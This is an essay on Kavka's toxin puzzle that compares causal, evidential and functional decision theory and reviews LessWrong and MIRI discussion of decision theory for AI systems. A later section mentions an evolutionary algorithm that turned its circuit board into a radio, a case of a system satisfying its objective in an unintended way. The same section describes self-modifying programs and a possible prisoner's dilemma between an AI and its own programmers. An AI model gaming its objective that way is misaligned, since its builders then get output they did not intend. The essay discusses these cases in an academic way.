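Drinking is better when *p* is greater than 0.505. The scanner only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the prize is a hundred times the cost of the illness. If *p* is 0.99, drinking is worth $980,000 and refusing is worth $10,000. Wapner's model uses formulas of the same form, but his probability is the chance that a lie detector reads the intention correctly, and he assumes that anyone who intends to drink will drink.

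A follower of CDT ignores *p* and refuses, since drinking cannot affect whether she has been paid.

A follower of EDT drinks the toxin if she hasn't checked her bank balance, but refuses if she has seen the money there. Before she checks, drinking would be good evidence that she has been paid, so she compares $980,000 for drinking with $10,000 for refusing. After she has seen the money, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she compares $990,000 for drinking with $1,000,000 for refusing. Since the billionaire pays by ten in the morning, she would be wise by her own standards to avoid her bank until the evening, and would even pay someone to keep the balance from her. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection to EDT using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which followers of EDT would pay for a blindfold.

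A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) drinks the toxin even after seeing the money in her account. She reasons that if she were to refuse, the scanner would probably have found no intention to drink, and the money would not be there.

| | Has not checked her balance | Has seen the money |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Refuses | Refuses |
| **EDT** | Drinks | Refuses |
| **FDT** | Drinks | Drinks |

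She can do slightly better by planning to drink only if she is paid, which Gauthier's proviso also allows. If the reading matches what she would do once paid, this plan is worth *p* × $990,000, or $980,100 when *p* is 0.99.

FDT and Gauthier's account differ on blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that does $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the victim will pay, and wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time. Someone who always refuses therefore loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who always pays. A follower of FDT refuses even after the blackmail letter has arrived, although refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. Gauthier's proviso would release her from a commitment to refuse, because keeping it would leave her much worse off than if she had never made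 it.

Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* describes an offer in which payment does not depend on the recipient's intention. A billionaire tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the recipient gets no money but may drink a toxin. If it lands tails, she gets a million dollars provided that she would have drunk the toxin had it landed heads. If the billionaire makes this offer only once and the coin lands heads, EDT gives her no reason to drink, because drinking can't be evidence that she will get any money. If he will repeat the offer, EDT does give her a reason, because drinking now is evidence that she would drink if later tosses landed heads.

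According to Pittard, standard CDT gives her no reason to drink in either case, because a rational person will judge the later tosses on their merits whatever she does after this one. He thinks this counts against CDT and supports the objection with another game. Two perfectly rational people in separate rooms each win a million dollars if at least one of them presses a button that gives a mild shock. If pressing is rational, each can be sure that the other will press, so neither press makes a difference and CDT cannot support pressing.

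FDT would recommend drinking even if the billionaire made Pittard's offer only once. Under this offer, the payment depends directly on what the recipient would do. If drinking the toxin is as bad for her as losing $10,000, being someone who would drink is worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $10,000, or $495,000, compared with nothing for being someone who would refuse.

### Reading an intention and predicting an act

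Kavka's scanner detects at midnight whether the agent intends to drink the toxin, and its reading may or may not depend on what she does later. Yudkowsky sets aside this difference between intention and action. In a footnote, he recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by cutting through a petrol station and considered this permissible as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in. Yudkowsky assumes that such tricks do not fool the predictor in Newcomb's problem. He defines a person's decision as what she ends up doing and excludes any "interim resolutions" she makes along the way, whereas Kavka's scanner detects just such a resolution.

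To allow for this, let *a* be the probability that the recipient is paid if her procedure's output for the afternoon is to drink, and *b* the probability if its output is to refuse. Under FDT, she should drink when (*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000 is greater than $10,000, that is, when *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point. The earlier calculation is the case where *a* is *p* and *b* is 1 − *p*.

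Suppose that the intention and the act are completely independent. At midnight she can form the intention to drink as easily as she can raise her arm, even while knowing that she will refuse. Then *a* and *b* are both 1. Intending and drinking are separate decisions, so FDT recommends intending to drink and then refusing, which wins her the full $1,000,000. CDT recommends the same.

If the intention has nothing to do with the act but she cannot form it at will, *a* and *b* are both 0. She should still refuse, and she gets nothing. The offer then resembles a case Yudkowsky considers unfair, in which a superintelligence monitors a woman's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. He does not think difficulty with such a test shows a defect in rationality, because the test rewards a way of thinking regardless of what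 she chooses.

Kavka, however, denies that the recipient can intend to drink while expecting to refuse. If he is right, her reading depends on her later choice, provided that she knows how she will reason. In effect, she is the predictor, because at midnight she predicts what she will do in the afternoon, and that prediction determines whether she can form the intention the scanner detects. She can intend to drink if her procedure's output is to drink, but not if it is to refuse, because she would foresee the refusal. So *a* is close to 1, *b* is close to 0, and FDT recommends drinking, which leaves her with $990,000.

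Kavka's explanation of why the intention is so hard to form thus provides the dependence that FDT requires. He can still reject FDT and say that drinking is a mistake when the money is already in the bank. But the link between intending an act and expecting to do it is not enough by itself to show that a rational person would fail the scan. Kavka also has to assume that she will reason in the afternoon as CDT recommends.

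Parfit's hitchhiker involves the same step from reading a mind to predicting an act. The driver detects lies, so she judges whether the hitchhiker is sincere now. Yudkowsky and Soares later describe her as predicting whether the hitchhiker will pay. The two descriptions are consistent because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the hitchhiker knows what she will do in the city.

People often know themselves less well than this. Someone might sincerely expect to drink, pass the scan and then lose her nerve. The more likely this is, the higher *b* is, but even if *b* were 0.3, it would be far below *a*, and FDT would still recommend drinking.

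It would be harder to find out what *a* and *b* are. Suppose that stubborn people tend to pass the scan and also tend to drink. The readings would match the acts very well, but stubbornness would be a common cause of both, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, so the match would give a follower of FDT no reason to drink. She needs to know how her own reading would differ if her procedure gave a different output. She could not learn this from a record of past recipients, and in Kavka's story there are no past recipients.

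Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the recipient can win the money without giving up CDT. He treats her decision as an event separate from the act it leads to. If she decides only when she is facing the toxin, the decision comes too late to affect the scanner, and she should refuse. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Ordinary causal reasoning then favours deciding to drink, because the reward outweighs the illness.

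On Spohn's demanding account, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. He adds that a person who expects to decide again later about the same act has not yet decided. He applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, but there he has to suppose that players were committed to taking one box before they had heard of the game, which he grants may be a weak point. The toxin puzzle does not have this problem, because the recipient hears the offer in time to decide.

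His solution works for someone who can decide at midnight and not reconsider. Kavka's terms allow her to reconsider, and if she did so using CDT, she would refuse to drink. She therefore needs something like McClennen's resoluteness. A follower of FDT does not, because she can reconsider with the vial in front of her and still decide to drink each time.

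## The puzzle on LessWrong, and what it shows about building AI systems

LessWrong is an online forum founded by Yudkowsky, where he and others discussed FDT and its forerunner, timeless decision theory. In a 2009 post, Yudkowsky listed problems that timeless decision theory could not yet solve, but he opened with one he thought it could, Parfit's hitchhiker. A reader asked in the comments whether that case is essentially the same as Kavka's toxin. Another replied that the two are very similar but differ in focus. The toxin puzzle is about whether someone can intend to do something while also intending to change her mind, whereas the hitchhiker case depends on another person's prediction.

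### How close the two cases are

In Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker, the fare is $100 and the driver reads faces as well as the psychologist Paul Ekman.

| | Kavka's toxin | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| **What the other party detects** | Whether she intends at midnight to drink | Whether she is sincere in saying she will pay |
| **When the benefit arrives** | By ten in the morning, before the time for drinking | On reaching town, before the time for paying |
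| **What she owes afterwards** | Nothing | $100 to the driver |

The cases differ most in what she owes. The driver made a trip in return for a promise and loses $100 if she breaks it, whereas the billionaire asked only for an intention and gains nothing from her illness. Most people would have a moral reason to pay the driver but not to drink, so the feeling that the hitchhiker ought to pay does not extend to drinking the toxin. Yudkowsky tries to exclude this moral reason by making both characters perfectly selfish, much as Gauthier set aside any obligation between his two farmers.

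The two cases also differ in a way that neither reader mentioned. The hitchhiker reaches the cash machine only if the driver believed her, so she has already had the ride when she decides whether to pay. The toxin recipient has the vial in front of her whether or not she passed the scan, so she may refuse to drink without ever having won the money.

The toxin puzzle is the harder case for anyone who thinks a benefit already received can be a reason to act, because there is no other reason to drink the toxin.

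### Whether a reliable scanner rules out refusing

A later post, *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, calls a decision theory reflexive if it can use information about an agent's own future decisions in making those decisions. FDT is meant to be reflexive. The post argues that no such theory is generally accepted, and compares the situation to set theory after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Mathematicians removed the contradiction by restricting which sets can be defined, and its author hopes for an equally decisive principle about decisions. The toxin puzzle comes up only in the comments.

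One commenter wrote that precommitment is impossible and that Kavka's puzzle illustrates this. The commenter argued that an earlier self cannot force a later self to do anything, so the person still has to decide when the time comes, and remembering a commitment is like getting advice from a close friend. Kavka claimed less, since he had to forbid precommitments that would have worked.

Another commenter replied that precommitment is trivial to program, and posted a few lines of code. The program looks up its current situation in a table of earlier commitments. If it finds an entry, it follows it. Otherwise, it runs its usual decision theory. The first commenter answered that the claim was about humans.

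Suppose the program's usual theory is CDT and someone makes it the toxin offer. Before midnight it stores "drink", because storing the entry will cause the payment. In the afternoon it finds the entry and drinks, without comparing $990,000 with $1,000,000. If the money has not come, the situation no longer matches the stored one, so the program reasons afresh and refuses to drink. But this works only if the program cannot edit its table. If it can edit the table, CDT will recommend deleting the entry once the money has arrived, and a scanner that could read the whole program would detect at midnight that this would happen.

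The code therefore solves an engineer's problem but not Kavka's, since his recipient is free to change her mind. Schwarz explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who has bound herself no longer makes a decision when the time comes, but blindly carries out a plan. He is willing to grant that ideally rational agents would bind themselves to take one box if they learned of Newcomb's problem before the prediction, but he denies that they would later be rationally deciding to take it.

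Another commenter goes further and rejects the toxin story as inconsistent. The commenter argues that a machine can detect intentions only if something at midnight already determines the later decision, while the argument against drinking assumes that nothing does. The commenter adds that an inconsistent thought experiment proves nothing.

This charge fails against Kavka. Three claims cannot all be true, though any two of them can: the scanner's reading always matches what the recipient does, she will refuse to drink the toxin, and she gets the money. Kavka holds that she will refuse and will not get the money, which is compatible with a perfect scanner.

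The objection is a bigger problem for the causal theorist's reasoning in the afternoon. If the reading always matches the act, nobody collects the million and then refuses to drink, yet CDT recommends refusing because $1,000,000 is more than $990,000. A causal theorist can answer that a woman with the money in the bank is able to refuse, even if nobody in her position ever does. Followers of FDT think the comparison should leave out an outcome her own decision procedure could never produce. The commenter has found where CDT and FDT disagree, and Kavka's story is consistent on either view.

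### Spohn's causal argument

The post's author at first counted Spohn among those who reject reflexive theories. In 1977, Spohn had argued that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. A person's probability for an event normally shows in the odds at which she will bet on it. But if someone offers the toxin recipient a bet that she will drink, the odds don't matter to her, because she can make sure she wins. She only has to ask whether the winnings are worth more than $10,000. A commenter then pointed to Spohn's 2012 paper, which defends taking one box, and the author added a correction.

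Spohn had favoured taking both boxes since 1976, but he came to think that causal theorists sound self-pitying when they complain that the world rewards irrationality. He argues that an early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. This argument relies on two diagrams of the same choice.

The simpler diagram shows only acts and events, with arrows for causes. Drinking leads to illness, and the scanner's reading leads to the reward. No arrow runs from drinking to the reading, so the recipient should refuse to drink. The fuller diagram adds her decision. If she makes it before midnight, one arrow runs from the decision to the reading and another to the drinking. When Spohn removes the decision to recover a simple diagram, he draws an arrow from drinking to the reading to record their common cause. This looks like backward causation, but he calls it a "shadow arrow" left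 by the removed decision. With that arrow included, an ordinary expected-value calculation favors drinking.

Spohn denies that this makes him an evidential theorist, and he uses smoking to explain why. He agrees with other causal theorists that one may as well smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. The toxin puzzle resembles this second case, except that the intention itself brings a benefit, the money, instead of a harm.

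The analysis so far assumes that the offer calls for a single decision. Spohn says nobody knows the right general rule for problems with several decisions, but he sketches a procedure that starts with the last one and works backwards. If the recipient will decide again in the afternoon, this procedure tells her to refuse to drink the toxin, and she can foresee that at midnight. Spohn's demanding account of what counts as having decided excludes cases where she will decide again.

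A LessWrong commenter complains that he assumes real precommitment is possible without arguing for it. He does appeal to the everyday experience of going to bed with a plan and carrying it out the next morning. This shows that people can decide in advance, but it is weaker evidence that they could commit to drinking the toxin, because most everyday plans still serve some purpose in the morning.

### Programs that others can read

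Unlike the recipient, who may be unable to stop herself from reconsidering, a programmer can decide whether a program will reconsider. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why researchers at MIRI wanted a theory of which decisions are best. They doubt that testing is enough. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A highly capable system will meet situations its builders never imagined, so they need to understand why its way of deciding should work there too.

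Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT goes wrong when others know how an agent decides. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT treats its copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 2*q* + 1, so the program defects. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

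Cooperating can be the better choice even when the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice 90 percent of the time, cooperating brings 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face such a dilemma with its own programmers if they can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate.

They grant that if someone can alter one program after the copying, CDT is right to recommend making it defect. But someone writing the program before the copying should not make it follow CDT. Timing matters in the same way in the toxin puzzle. Someone who could redesign the recipient after the scan would make her refuse to drink, while someone designing her before the scan would make her drink.

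Suppose developers examine a program in the evening and give it extra computing time only if they expect it to finish a burdensome task the next day, after it has used the time. If they run its code on the next day's situation, they can predict what it will do without having to identify an intention. That removes much of the doubt about whether Kavka's scanner gives FDT the dependence it requires. The doubt remains if the developers rely on a rough sign, such as how the program describes its plans.

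Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers should look beyond CDT because some programs can rewrite themselves. In his 2009 post, he argues that any such agent that expects to face problems like the hitchhiker's will soon turn itself into one that no longer regrets its own rationality. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, he extends the claim to agents that follow EDT, which he says would also choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker on a large class of problems.

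By the same reasoning, if a program that follows CDT learns of the toxin offer before midnight, it will modify itself so that it will drink the toxin. It won't do this if it learns of the offer later. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that drinking is a mistake.

### Rational acts and well-built agents

The philosopher William MacAskill takes that position in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay posted on LessWrong. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which holds that an agent who is certain of her situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Under this principle, a recipient who has seen the money in her account should refuse to drink the toxin, whereas under FDT she should drink it.

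MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse two kinds of assessment. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT end up richer, they are comparing procedures for making decisions, and a good procedure can produce a bad act. He prefers what he calls global CDT, a standard for judging acts, characters and rules alike by their effects. On this view the hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, although paying is the wrong act once she is in town. By the same reasoning, it is good to be the sort of person who drinks the toxin, even though drinking it is wrong.

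Abram Demski, who has worked on decision theory at MIRI, replied in the comments. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. He also thinks one should assess a whole policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that might arise, by the probabilities that held before the agent learned which situation she was in. Drinking if the money arrives is a far better policy than refusing, judged by the probabilities that held before the scan.

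MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone who expected to prefer avocado, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should obviously order hummus. Demski answers that his standard agrees, because the best policy was always to order whichever she turned out to prefer. Her order does not affect which sandwich she likes, but what the recipient would do after being paid affects whether she is paid at all, so the best policy can require an act that looks worse once she knows her situation. Demski's reply shows that his standard does not ignore evidence. MacAskill can still ask why the recipient should care about the chances as they stood before midnight, now that she knows how things turned out.

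Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane", and points out that success depends on what one counts. Among people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how often they get to see the million. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this, but he thinks the best design depends on the agent's surroundings.

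His example is Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version. Those committed to taking one box in the original leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000. A second billionaire could likewise reward only people who would fail Kavka's scan.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a test unfair, because it rewards people for what they would do in some other problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since the original predictor also rewards a disposition. But the tests do differ, because the original predictor responds to the choice the player is making. Even so, an engineer has to prepare for unfair tests if they are likely. One of Schwarz's readers argues that they are unlikely, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, and hardly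 anyone rewards untrustworthiness.

Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about more than its own payoff. An agent that cared about others would cooperate with its twin, and a proud one would defy a blackmailer. In the toxin case, a builder could give the agent a dislike of breaking resolutions that outweighs $10,000. Drinking would then be its best act even under CDT, so the agent could foresee that it would drink and would pass the scan. Kavka's terms exclude such an agent, but a builder has no reason to exclude it. However, the agent would also keep foolish resolutions unless its dislike were limited by something like Gauthier's proviso.

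Schwarz also describes a case in which the benefit already received is the agent's own life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that. He benefits from his father's disposition to have children rather than his own, whereas the toxin recipient benefits from being disposed to drink. This makes FDT's advice harder to defend by asking which agents are worth building.

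In the 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to end the dispute by proposing that people commit themselves now to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has done this pays the driver out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she can admit at the cash machine that paying is irrational. Schmied thinks this gives the same practical advice as FDT without its strange claims about rationality, but he believes the framing fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran writes that CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT identifies the rational algorithm.

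This division applies more easily to the hitchhiker than to the toxin. A driver who predicts behaviour only needs to see that the hitchhiker will pay, whatever she thinks of paying. The toxin recipient has to intend to drink, and if she accepts the division, she expects to have better reason not to drink. She cannot rationally form that intention under Bratman's linking principle, but she can under Rudy-Hiller's weaker one, provided she foresees that loyalty to her earlier self will move her to drink. Developers who test a program by running its code don't have to settle this question, because they only need to know what the program will do.
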